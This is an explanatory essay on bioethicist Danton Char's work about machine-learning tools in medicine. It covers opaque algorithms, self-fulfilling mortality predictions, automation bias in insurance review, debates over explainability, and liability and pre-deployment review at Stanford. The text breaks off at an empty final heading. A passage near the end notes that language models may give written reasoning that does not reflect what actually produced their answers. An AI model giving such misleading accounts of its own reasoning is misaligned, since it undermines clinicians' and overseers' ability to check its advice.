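# Danton Char on opacity, trust and clinician responsibility when algorithms advise care

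## What did Danton Char warn would happen when algorithms advise doctors?

Danton Char is a paediatric cardiac anaesthesiologist and bioethicist at Stanford University who has written since 2018 about how medicine changes when software advises clinicians. His Stanford profile page, *Danton Char*, lists appointments in the anaesthesia department and the Center for Biomedical Ethics. He wrote nearly all of this work with co-authors, so most of the claims associated with his name are joint ones.

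The software at issue is mostly machine learning, which bases its predictions or recommendations on patterns in data, whereas older software followed rules that people wrote by hand. A machine-learning tool can use the records of thousands of past patients to estimate a new patient's risk of dying in hospital or to find signs of disease in a scan. Some of these tools are black boxes, meaning that their users, and sometimes their makers, cannot inspect how they produce an output from an input. Char's worry about them is based on an old idea in law and medical ethics, the fiduciary relationship, in which one party must act in the other's interest, as a physician must for a patient.

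### How a tool becomes an actor

Danton Char, Nigam Shah and David Magnus set out the warning in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, a short 2018 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. Shah works on medical informatics at Stanford, and Magnus directed the university's bioethics centre. They expected machine learning to improve care substantially, and wrote about what could undermine that improvement.

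Char and his coauthors start with hospital staffing. Doctors increasingly work in shifts, so fewer of them follow an illness from its first appearance to its final outcome. Doctors used to learn how a disease progresses largely from their own experience. That knowledge now comes increasingly from published studies and health systems' data, which Char and his coauthors call the "collective medical mind". They see real opportunity in learning from it. But a clinician who has seen only parts of a disease's course has less experience for checking what the studies and data appear to show.

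Char and his coauthors warned that clinicians may come to rely on an algorithm for diagnoses and treatment advice instead of treating it as support. The tool could gain this authority, which "was perhaps never intended", without anyone deciding to give it. They also warned about developers building one side's approach into an algorithm too early. Specialists often disagree about the correct diagnosis or the best practice, and the algorithm can give one approach a legitimacy that the data do not support. They concluded that once clinicians rely on these tools, the tools become "important actors in the therapeutic relationship". The principles that guide clinicians, such as beneficence (acting for the patient's good) and respect for patients, would then have to apply to the tools as well.

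The warning was a forecast, and the article has no figures on how many clinicians still follow a disease through its full course or how much doctors in 2018 deferred to software.

The word "actor" is also ambiguous. The authors write that a learning health care system "will have agency", and in an interview with Vesely, in *Ethical questions journalists should consider when reporting on AI in health care*, Char asked what responsibilities such systems have towards patients. Both remarks can suggest that software itself has moral duties. The argument does not depend on that claim, because a tool that changes what a doctor believes about a patient's prospects changes the patient's care whether or not the tool has duties.

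Later writers have mostly claimed only that these systems influence decisions. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) describes a three-sided encounter of patient, clinician and system. In its account, the system can affect the decision without moral or legal agency, because it can change what both people see and how much authority they give a recommendation. *Can health technologies be "care optimizers"?* (2026) similarly holds that technologies lack moral agency but are "far from passive". On this reading, the demand that medical ethics bind the tool falls on the people who build, buy and configure it. Char, Shah and Magnus partly made this point when they wrote that developers could build systems to reflect ethical standards. They left open whether policy, programming or task forces should ensure this, and they did not say who should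 answer for a tool's mistakes.

### Loyalty and confidentiality

Char and his coauthors saw clinical medicine as fundamentally a compact between one patient and one physician. They thought this compact was already weakening before algorithms arrived, because patients increasingly deal with a health system in which personal responsibility gets lost. Machine learning involves more parties, including the company that designs the tool and the hospital that buys it, and neither is likely to be the person treating the patient. A physician can be loyal to a patient and still pass on advice shaped by someone else's interests.

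Char and colleagues took their examples of bad intent from other industries. Uber's Greyball predicted which riders might be undercover law-enforcement officers so the company could evade local regulations. Volkswagen's software cut a car's nitrogen oxide emissions during tests. They suggested that a medical tool might steer clinicians towards actions that raise a hospital's quality scores without improving care, or recommend drugs and devices in which its designers hold a stake. Magnus asked Hannon (2018), in *Researchers say use of artificial intelligence in medicine raises ethical questions*, "What if the algorithm is designed around the goal of saving money?"

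Char gave Vesely a more ambiguous case, a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die within 30 days. Care in the last month of life is expensive, and a health system could use the prediction either to offer these patients better-targeted care early or to limit what it spends on them. A doctor who sees only a recommendation may not know which goal shaped it. This was conjecture in 2018, because Char and his coauthors named no clinical tool that had worked this way.

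Decision-support software strains confidentiality because it works from the electronic record, and a physician who wants to keep something truly private has to leave it out of that record. If a patient asks a doctor to omit a psychiatric history, for example, the software's advice will take no account of it. A patient whose data are missing altogether cannot benefit from the analysis at all. Omissions always carried some risk, since the next doctor would not know the facts either, but Char and his coauthors argue that patients now give up more by keeping information private. They do not blame machine learning for starting the decline of medical confidentiality, and cite a 1982 article that had already called it "decrepit".

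### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The most concrete danger in the 2018 article is that if clinicians always withdraw care from patients with a certain finding, such as extreme prematurity or a brain injury, a machine-learning system may classify that finding as always fatal.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose 100 patients arrive with a severe brain injury, and 30 of them would survive if doctors treated everyone. Expecting the worst, the doctors withdraw care from 90, who all die. They treat the other 10, and 3 survive. The records now show 97 deaths among 100 patients. A model trained on those records puts the next such patient's risk of death at 97% and advises withdrawal. If doctors follow the advice, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct. Yet 27 of the 97 patients who died would have lived with treatment. The predicted risk reflects the doctors' past decisions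 as well as the injury, but it is presented as the patient's prognosis.

An analyst could avoid the trap by looking only at the treated patients, 3 in 10 of whom survived. That requires records that mark each withdrawal of care, and enough treated patients who resemble the untreated ones. Large databases can lack such records. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, predicted hospital deaths among neurological intensive-care patients from two American databases. Withdrawal was not defined or recorded consistently enough to separate deaths after treatment was limited from deaths despite full treatment. When they tested the model on 5,236 patients from the second database, about 70% of those it classed as high risk left hospital alive. They therefore rule out using the model alone to decide whether to limit or withdraw treatment.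 Their results are much less extreme than the "always fatal" case of 2018. In practice the bias probably inflates a risk estimate without making death look certain, which would also make the bias harder to spot.

Checking the model's accuracy after a hospital adopts it may not expose the problem. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome was given a higher predicted chance of it than a randomly chosen patient who did not (ties count half). They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays level or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before. They proved that a model can be both in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, one treatment, and a hospital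 that had previously treated everybody or nobody.

In a second invented example, a hospital has always treated everyone. Thirty of 100 patients with severe injuries survive, as do 90 of 100 with milder injuries. A model that predicts survival from severity alone has an AUC of 0.81. The hospital then stops treating the severe group, and all 100 of them die. The AUC rises to 0.95, so the model looks better even though 30 more patients have died.

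van Amsterdam and colleagues also looked at calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. They showed that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has left outcomes as they were. A hospital that wants to know whether a model helps has to compare what happens to patients with and without it. The proof does not cover the mixed practice in Char's scenario, where doctors had treated some patients and not others, but the lesson about accuracy carries over.

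A mistaken prognosis can be impossible to detect in a single patient. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021) describes the hypothetical case of Hans, a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest, whose doctors and family withdraw support because of a poor prognosis. Once they do, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

The same loop can occur without a computer. Becker, Baxter and Cohen described it for bleeding in the brain in 2001, in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*. They found that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of outcome, and warned that withdrawing support biases predictive models. A later study supports them, though its 109 patients were a selected group, drawn from 417. According to UMEM Educational Pearls, a University of Maryland teaching series, 20.2% of them died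 within 30 days, whereas a standard severity scale called the ICH Score predicted about 50%.

Evidence on traumatic brain injury also suggests that the loop in Char's example could occur in practice. Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024) reports on 1,392 patients at 18 American trauma centres. Researchers matched patients who had died after withdrawal of life support with similar patients whose treatment had continued. More than 40% of the survivors in the second group recovered at least some independence. The matching relied on patient records, and doctors at the bedside may have seen signs that the records missed, so the figure can't show how many of the patients who died would have recovered.

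### An old kind of authority

Human judgement and paper scores already produced self-fulfilling prophecies, but algorithms may make them much harder to break. In *Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications* (2020), Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner noted that outside health care, people who challenged an algorithm's recommendation often had to produce far stronger evidence than the algorithm was based on. They credit this observation to the writer Cathy O'Neil and offer no medical example. If the same is true in hospitals, a doctor who doubted the 97% figure would have to show that patients like this one survive with treatment, and past practice has left almost no such patients to point to.

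Older tools already had much of this authority. Care protocols tie treatments to thresholds in risk models. For example, doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs above a certain predicted risk of heart attack. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer exists partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Users also apply such tools to decisions they weren't designed for. IMPACT, which estimates the risk of death or severe disability after brain injury, was "never designed to make individual patient decisions", the neurosurgery researcher Shawn Eagle says in UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026). Some patients it rated as high risk later regained functional independence.

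Automated readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) give some idea of how much doctors defer to software. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 Swedish primary-care patients in whom software had reported one of these two rhythm disorders. The software was wrong in 89 patients. Physicians did not correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients received blood thinners they should not have had. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) found that physicians changed about 30% of automated readings across 159,630 recordings. Those with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years. This fits Char's fear about less experienced clinicians, but the rate was only 28.4% among the most senior, and the changes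 were not necessarily corrections.

The 2020 paper accepts much of this. It finds no sound reason to treat machine learning in health care as exceptional, and notes that computer aids for reading ECGs and mammograms looked valuable in early studies but showed no benefit in actual use. This narrows the 2018 warning to the particular ways machine learning worsens a familiar hazard, unearned authority. Clinicians can see the items and points in a printed score but not the reasoning of a black box. Developers can also retrain a model on records of care that the model itself influenced, whereas a printed score stays fixed until somebody revises it.

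### Insurance reviewers and the AI-written summary

In 2026 Char applied the idea to people who never meet the patient. With the law professor Michelle Mello, Artem Trotsyuk and Abdoul Jalil Djiberou Mahamadou, he wrote an article in Health Affairs and a policy brief, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026). Both discuss utilisation review, in which American insurers decide whether to pay for care a physician has recommended. Much of it is prior authorisation, where the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. In a 2024 survey of large insurers in 16 states, 37% reported using AI for prior authorisation and 44% for claims.

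Many plans must by law have a medical professional review every denial. According to the brief, this may not protect patients much when software has prepared the file. A reviewer who starts from an AI-written summary may form a notion of the "right" answer before looking at any evidence. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, the Health Affairs article calls this anchoring. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed, and of pressure from employers to side with the tool. In the 2018 scenario the tool gained authority by giving advice, but here it can do so just by determining what the reviewer reads first.

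Self-fulfilling prophecies also arise in insurance appeals. Some tools predict whether an appeal against a denial will succeed, based on the insurer's past decisions. If an insurer has rejected most appeals, future appeals will look hopeless, which gives the insurer a perverse incentive to keep rejecting them.

Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the more complex ones without an AI-curated summary and a recommendation to deny. They accept that this will save less time. The proposal goes further than rules such as California's Physicians Make Decisions Act. According to Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*, that law bars denials of medically necessary care based solely on an algorithm and requires a licensed human to review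 them. A licensed reviewer who read the AI summary first and then agreed with it would seem to satisfy the law.

Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* accepts a role for AI in insurance. It reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans within the federal programme for older Americans, approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023. Software could approve the clear cases at once and leave reviewers more time for hard ones. It could also help doctors' staff submit complete requests, and it could draft appeals, which matter because nearly 82% of appealed denials in those plans were fully or partly reversed.

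No one yet knows whether AI-written summaries cause wrongful denials. The Health Affairs article concedes that no study has compared denial rates, or the rate of denials later reversed, in reviews with and without AI. It also calls for a simpler figure, the time human reviewers spend on files they deny, which insurers have not released.

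## Must a clinician understand how the algorithm reaches its advice?

In 2018 Char and colleagues wrote that physicians who use machine-learning systems "can become more educated" about how developers build them, which data they learn from and what their limits are. They added that remaining ignorant of how a system is built, or letting developers build it as a black box, could lead to ethically problematic outcomes. In Stanford's press release, Hannon turned this mild recommendation into an obligation, writing that physicians "must adequately understand" how people create algorithms and must also understand how the models function. The release later quotes the original sentence, which says "can".

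The two versions differ a good deal in practice because a doctor's ignorance and a tool's opacity are separate problems. When Char spoke to Vesely that year, he used the term "black box" for both the absence of transparency and the lack of understanding among health care providers. Training or a good manual can teach a doctor how a tool works, but neither helps when the model's own developers can't follow it. A strict duty to understand such a model would in effect bar doctors from using it.

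### Auditability

Char gave a fuller answer in a 2020 American Journal of Bioethics paper with Abràmoff, of the University of Iowa, and Feudtner, of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The three follow a tool along a "pipeline" from conception through development, calibration and implementation, with evaluation and oversight running in parallel, and list the ethical questions that arise along the way. At calibration, for example, developers make a value judgement about how many missed cases to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Char and colleagues raise the question of understanding at conception, where they call it auditability.

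A tool is auditable if the people who rely on it can check its purpose, data, testing and output. Developers first have to declare what the tool is for and what it should achieve. Otherwise clinicians, patients and regulators can't decide whether they support the goal or whether the tool is likely to reach it. Developers then let others inspect the algorithm's design, training data, training process and validation methods. Before the first clinical use, they also set the study design, outcome measures and analysis, as researchers do in clinical trials, so that an auditor can later compare the plan with what happened.

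An audit can go out of date. Char and colleagues want developers to state whether a tool is "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same output, or keeps learning from new patients. A tool that keeps learning may no longer match the version the auditors examined. Even a locked tool can lose accuracy as populations, technology and care change, so they want hospitals to inspect it periodically, like any other device. Focus groups in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also raised the difficulty of keeping tools auditable over time.

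Clinicians seem to want much of this information. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know whom the training data covered, so they could judge whether their own patient resembled those people. They also wanted specific warnings about misuse, and measures of performance more relevant to clinical decisions than the AUC. Mingels and colleagues describe the misuse of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. Researchers applied it to the choice of initial treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations.

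Participants wanted deeper technical explanation to be optional. The sample was small, and all the clinicians worked in academic or specialised centres. But *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) has similar priorities. It lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before they trust a tool, which include whether anyone has studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong, but not how the model works internally.

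### The MRI scanner and the neural network

Char and colleagues compare machine-learning tools with MRI scanners. A doctor who uses a scanner may not know how it works, but an engineer could take it apart and explain it. With some machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, even the designers may be unable to explain how the system learns. If the comparison is right, a doctor's ignorance is acceptable as long as some expert can inspect the mechanism, but no expert can do that for a black box.

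*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes two ways experts can fail to explain a neural network. Training opacity means they can't say how the data produced the model's internal settings, and inference opacity means they can't say why a particular input leads to a particular output. The MRI comparison mentions only the learning, but a doctor treating a patient has more reason to worry about inference opacity. An engineer can fully describe a network's layers and training procedure and still be unable to say why the network classed a particular scan as diseased.

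The 2020 paper is less clear about what should follow. Char and colleagues write that stakeholders don't need to understand a tool's inner workings in detail, but in the next paragraph they require "an explainable architecture" that resembles the way physicians reason and links directly to clinical evidence. They also say that anyone who bases a clinical decision on the output should be able to interpret how the tool functions. An MRI scanner would fail these requirements, since many doctors who rely on its images can't explain how it makes them and nothing inside it resembles a physician's reasoning.

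The two passages fit together if doctors need to recognise a tool's main steps without knowing the computation behind them. For example, software might mark the haemorrhages in a photograph of the retina and then grade the eye disease from those marks. A doctor could check the marks without knowing how the software found them. A network that went straight from pixels to a grade would give the doctor no intermediate step to check, even if its developers had kept perfect records of its data and testing. On this reading, auditability requires developers to document a tool and also to design it with steps that doctors can recognise, so a well-documented black box would not be auditable.

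Char and colleagues defend the restriction on grounds of safety. They argue that black-box neural networks are more vulnerable to "catastrophic failures" and to hidden biases in the training data than more explainable designs are, even when developers use a separate method to explain the output afterwards (a post hoc explanation). They cite earlier papers for this and present no new data.

A rule in favour of explainable architectures would also help firms that already build them. Abràmoff disclosed that he is the founder and chief executive of Digital Diagnostics and holds patents related to the article's subject. The company hosts the paper by Char and colleagues on its website. The article opens with the American regulator's authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic system and cites Abràmoff's own trial of such a system, but it doesn't describe how the system works inside, so readers can't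 tell from it whether the rule would favour his product.

### Interpretable models and added explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts post hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, so that people can follow how they get from input to output. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. So every explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten.

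Even if a second model built to explain the first gives all the same answers, it can reach them from different information. Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog. One explains why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute, yet they look essentially the same.

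One way to build an interpretable model is to search among simple sets of rules for the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only when that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A search of this kind, run on data from Broward County, Florida, found three rules for predicting whether someone would be arrested again, based on age, sex and past offences. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.

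Rudin had never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black-box model. She suggested banning black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring sellers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Her case is strongest when the data are tables of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. She accepts that deep learning greatly improved image recognition, but she thinks developers can make image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

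In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues share her doubts about added explanations. The explaining algorithm learns from the black box's predictions, and the reasons it gives may have no causal connection with them. Doctors then get what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the tool works. Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and the explanation may mislead people investigating a mistake.

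Babic and colleagues disagree with Rudin about how often medicine needs interpretable models. They would accept a black box for detecting abnormal heart rhythms if it is more accurate. If a tool helps decide which patients get a scarce dialysis machine, they prefer an interpretable model even if it is somewhat less accurate, because fair rationing requires clear rules set in advance.

Char and colleagues are closer to Rudin, because an "explainable architecture" makes the model itself understandable. Rudin's proposed ban would still allow a black box where no interpretable model performs as well. Char and colleagues state no such exception, so their wording is stricter in that respect.

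Hatherley and colleagues think that critics ask too much of post hoc explanations. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they actually reached a judgement, and scientists learn from models that they know to be literally false. An explanation can be useful if it helps a doctor predict how the tool would respond to different inputs, and Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations did this. They would combine such explanations with information about who designed the system and how they tried to avoid bias. This proposal resembles the documentation half of auditability, without the restriction on design.

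### Drugs that doctors can't fully explain

Medicine already relies on many treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. In *Planning for the Known Unknown*, an editorial in the same issue as the pipeline paper, Chen and Verghese (2020) welcomed the framework but objected on these grounds to its demand for explainability. They asked whether doctors know how acetaminophen (paracetamol) works, or anaesthesia, which is Char's own specialty, or how a laboratory machine arrives at a sodium reading.

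Some philosophers conclude that proven accuracy matters more than explanation, and that plausible explanations can do harm. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. It took clinical trials to show that this theory was false.

Both sides can appeal to a well-known pneumonia model. Researchers found that a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. Defenders of accuracy reply that the network was right about patients who get the usual care, and would mislead only someone who used it to decide who needs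 intensive care. They would test each tool for one specific decision and restrict it to that decision. This is sound advice, but somebody still has to notice that a prediction depends on past treatment, which is easier with a transparent model.

The way AI devices reach the market also weakens the comparison with drugs. Babic and colleagues point out that many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug and trust it because the regulator approved it and other experts have examined it. They also report that the makers of most AI devices on the American market by 2021 had to show only that a device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The drug comparison can justify trust in a black box that has passed comparable tests, but it gives little reason to trust one that hasn't. Babic and colleagues therefore want more trials that measure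 how higher-risk tools perform when their intended users use them.

Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen (2018) had taken a middle position in *Machine learning in medicine*. They held that developers must tell doctors the general logic behind a tool's decisions, because doctors can't inform patients about a device unless they understand at least the basics of how it works. How much doctors must understand is unclear. In the paper's hypothetical example, software predicts genetic mutations from images of tumour tissue, and its users don't know which features of the image it relies on. A doctor could say that the software learned from earlier slides, but that is true of most such tools and gives no reason to trust this result.

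Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 paper by Babic and colleagues. The later paper still urges health professionals to learn what they can about AI, but it emphasizes testing much more than explanation.

### Experiments on explanations

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) argues that explanations are useful in practice because they should help a doctor who disagrees with a tool see which of them is wrong, mostly when the tool's error is systematic.

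In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians use AI predictions. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. They judged two cases without AI and six with it, three of them using predictions from a systematically biased model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that researchers still had much to do to improve explanation tools, so the result may not hold for every kind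 of explanation.

A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), measured separately how often participants followed correct advice and how often they overrode wrong advice. Plain-language explanations raised the share of correct advice they followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. If the advice were right in 800 of 1,000 cases, explanations would add about 38 correct answers from following good advice and lose about 5 from overriding bad advice. People would get more answers right overall without becoming better at catching the tool's mistakes.

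Explanations may also add little beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with AI predictions. Adding a saliency map raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Other results are more encouraging. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI came with saliency maps. The experts in that study were also more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the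 review also lists it among three experiments in which reliance on AI sometimes came with over-reliance or related biases. Explanations can help doctors catch errors in some settings, but a hospital can't assume they will in its own.

### Language models that give reasons

Large language models complicate the debate because they can give reasons in fluent prose. Many also write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps can influence the answer but may not accurately record what produced it. A model might recommend a drug because of a pattern in its training data but give a pharmacological argument for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) warns that both saliency maps and written rationales can make a system seem more interpretable than it is.

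Language models expose a gap in the 2020 standard. A model whose output reads like a physician's argument and cites clinical studies might seem to have the familiar reasoning and link to evidence that Char and colleagues required, but it is still a neural network of the kind they warned about. An auditor applying their standard would have to examine the model's architecture and give little weight to its explanations of its own reasoning.

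Written reasons may also persuade people more than they should. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) distinguishes chains of thought from post hoc explanations but draws a parallel between them. Almost every type of explanation researchers have tested has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. Expertise seems to offer some protection. The same paper describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions that included explanations from language models. Lay participants who saw these explanations became more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

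A doctor can use a model's stated reasons without knowing whether they produced the answer. If the model cites a kidney test and a dosing guideline, the doctor can look up both and see whether the recommendation follows from them. This takes time, and the doctor has to know the field well enough to notice what the model left out.

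## Who is responsible when the algorithm is wrong?

In his 2018 interview with Vesely, Char asked who is responsible if a decision guided by machine learning turns out badly, but did not answer. In the 2020 pipeline paper, Char and colleagues deliberately leave the question open. They write that their framework "does not address the issue of who should be responsible for what", because they wanted to help people spot ethical problems regardless of who has to solve them.

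Char has partly answered this question in other joint work. He and Abràmoff have tied responsibility to how much a tool decides by itself. He and colleagues at Stanford have also helped set up a review in which reviewers ask, before the hospital starts using a tool, who will be responsible for it.

### Assistive and autonomous tools

In the pipeline paper, Char and colleagues want developers to declare whether their tool is assistive or autonomous, because the choice affects who takes on responsibility and legal liability. An assistive tool makes a recommendation that a clinician interprets before deciding anything, as when software marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram for a radiologist. An autonomous tool gives a diagnosis or a management decision that no human interprets. One example is software that reads photographs of the retina in a family doctor's clinic and reports diabetic eye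 disease without an eye specialist looking at the photographs.

A few months earlier, Abràmoff, Tobey and Char had gone further in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020). Their rules for evaluating autonomous systems include accountability for medical liability, and they describe these systems as ones "where the autonomous AI creator assumes medical liability". In a book chapter he wrote alone, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Safety and Trust*, Abràmoff says that the clinician remains liable for the medical decision when using an assistive tool.

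The rule makes sense because a family doctor whose clinic runs the retinal test usually can't read the photographs well enough to notice a wrong result, while the maker can test and correct the software.

But liability has to come from a contract, an insurance policy or the law, not just a definition. If a firm sold the same software and refused liability, its product would not count as autonomous AI under the article's opening description, yet patients would get the same unreviewed diagnosis. Abràmoff's company, then called IDx and now Digital Diagnostics, bought liability and malpractice insurance for its retinal system. It accepted liability for harm from the system's diagnoses when clinics use the device properly and "on-label" (for its authorised purpose).

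That condition can leave a missed diagnosis outside the maker's promise. Char and colleagues warn in the pipeline paper that patients or clinicians may think a test for diabetic eye disease is a general eye examination. A patient with glaucoma might go home reassured by a negative result. If the software was right about diabetic eye disease, the promise would not cover the missed glaucoma.

The company also had an interest in the rule. Abràmoff worked for IDx, Tobey worked for the law firm DLA Piper, and the University of Iowa's record of the article lists IDx among its funders. Accepting liability costs a company money, but it removes a reason for clinics to refuse the product.

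Char and colleagues cite speculation that users may feel a tool removes their liability. Under Abràmoff's rule, users of an assistive tool would be mistaken to feel this. Citing O'Neil, they also report that people tend to judge a machine's error more severely than a human's. Char and colleagues see no justification for this when the two errors are equally likely and equally harmful, and call it a pro-human or anti-machine bias.

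Newer experiments suggest that the tendency is not universal. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants, using scenarios from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the first two studies, participants gave more blame to agents that had broken a norm than to agents that had followed it, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines.

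### Finding an owner before deployment

Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, reviews proposed AI tools with a FURM assessment of whether the model is fair, useful and reliable. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Char and Michelle Mello created the ethics part of the assessment. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024), which has 24 authors including Char, describes the whole process.

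The assessment has three stages. Reviewers first examine what problem the tool addresses, what it would cost and which ethical issues it raises. They then work out how to install it, and finally plan how to measure its effects. For the ethics part they interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and sometimes administrators and IT staff, about seven principles:

| Principle | Examples of what reviewers ask |
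|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who takes responsibility for the model's performance after deployment? Are the lines of accountability between developer, IT staff and clinicians clear? |
| Equity | Do the data fairly represent this hospital's patients? Might the model work less well for some groups? |
| Traceability | Are the model's methods transparent and auditable? |
| Reliability | Has anyone tested its safety in a similar setting? |
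| Governance | Can staff detect harm and switch the model off? |
| Nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) | What evidence suggests that patients will benefit? Could they end up worse off? |
| Autonomy | Does the model help or hinder patients' own decisions? What should the hospital tell them? |

When assessing responsibility, reviewers also ask how badly a failure might harm the hospital itself. In the second stage, they identify "owners" for the tool. One person from the clinical department champions it and acts as the point of contact, another controls its budget, and a third manages the computing. None of these roles makes its holder answerable for an injured patient, though staff can call the clinical owner when the tool malfunctions.

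Callahan and colleagues report on the first six tools to go through the first stage. Two advanced to implementation: a screening tool for peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) and one that improves documentation and billing codes for inpatients. The paper explains why three others did not. A tool for spotting heart attacks in the emergency department would affect only about 150 patients a year, while a sepsis detector and a tool for reducing emergency visits by cancer patients had unfavourable cost projections.

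The sixth tool used CT scans to estimate the calcium in patients' coronary arteries, a sign of heart disease. It would have affected about 5,800 patients a year and could have paid for itself, but reviewers could not tell who would follow up on the scores. Suppose a lung specialist orders a chest scan for a patient with a cough, and the software reports heavy calcium deposits. The radiologist was looking for lung disease, the specialist does not normally prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs, and the family doctor may never see the report. If the patient has a heart attack two years later, each of them can plausibly say the score was someone else's concern. Under the rule for assistive tools, the clinician who interprets the result remains liable, but the rule does not settle who is liable if the hospital hasn't decided which clinician should interpret it.

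The same problem arose with software for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations*, a slide presentation for the US National Institutes of Health, Char noted that Stanford had no dedicated response team for the condition, so no clinical department "owned" its care. No clear use for the tool emerged from interviews.

Char and Mello's lab, HEAL-AI, now aims to speak with eight to ten people for each ethics assessment and finish within 30 days. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the lab advises a committee at Stanford Health Care, which decides whether to go ahead, and the lab sometimes helps the organisation say no. Some uses of AI skip the process. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, Nigam Shah gives the example of transcribing a Zoom meeting.

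### The mortality predictor

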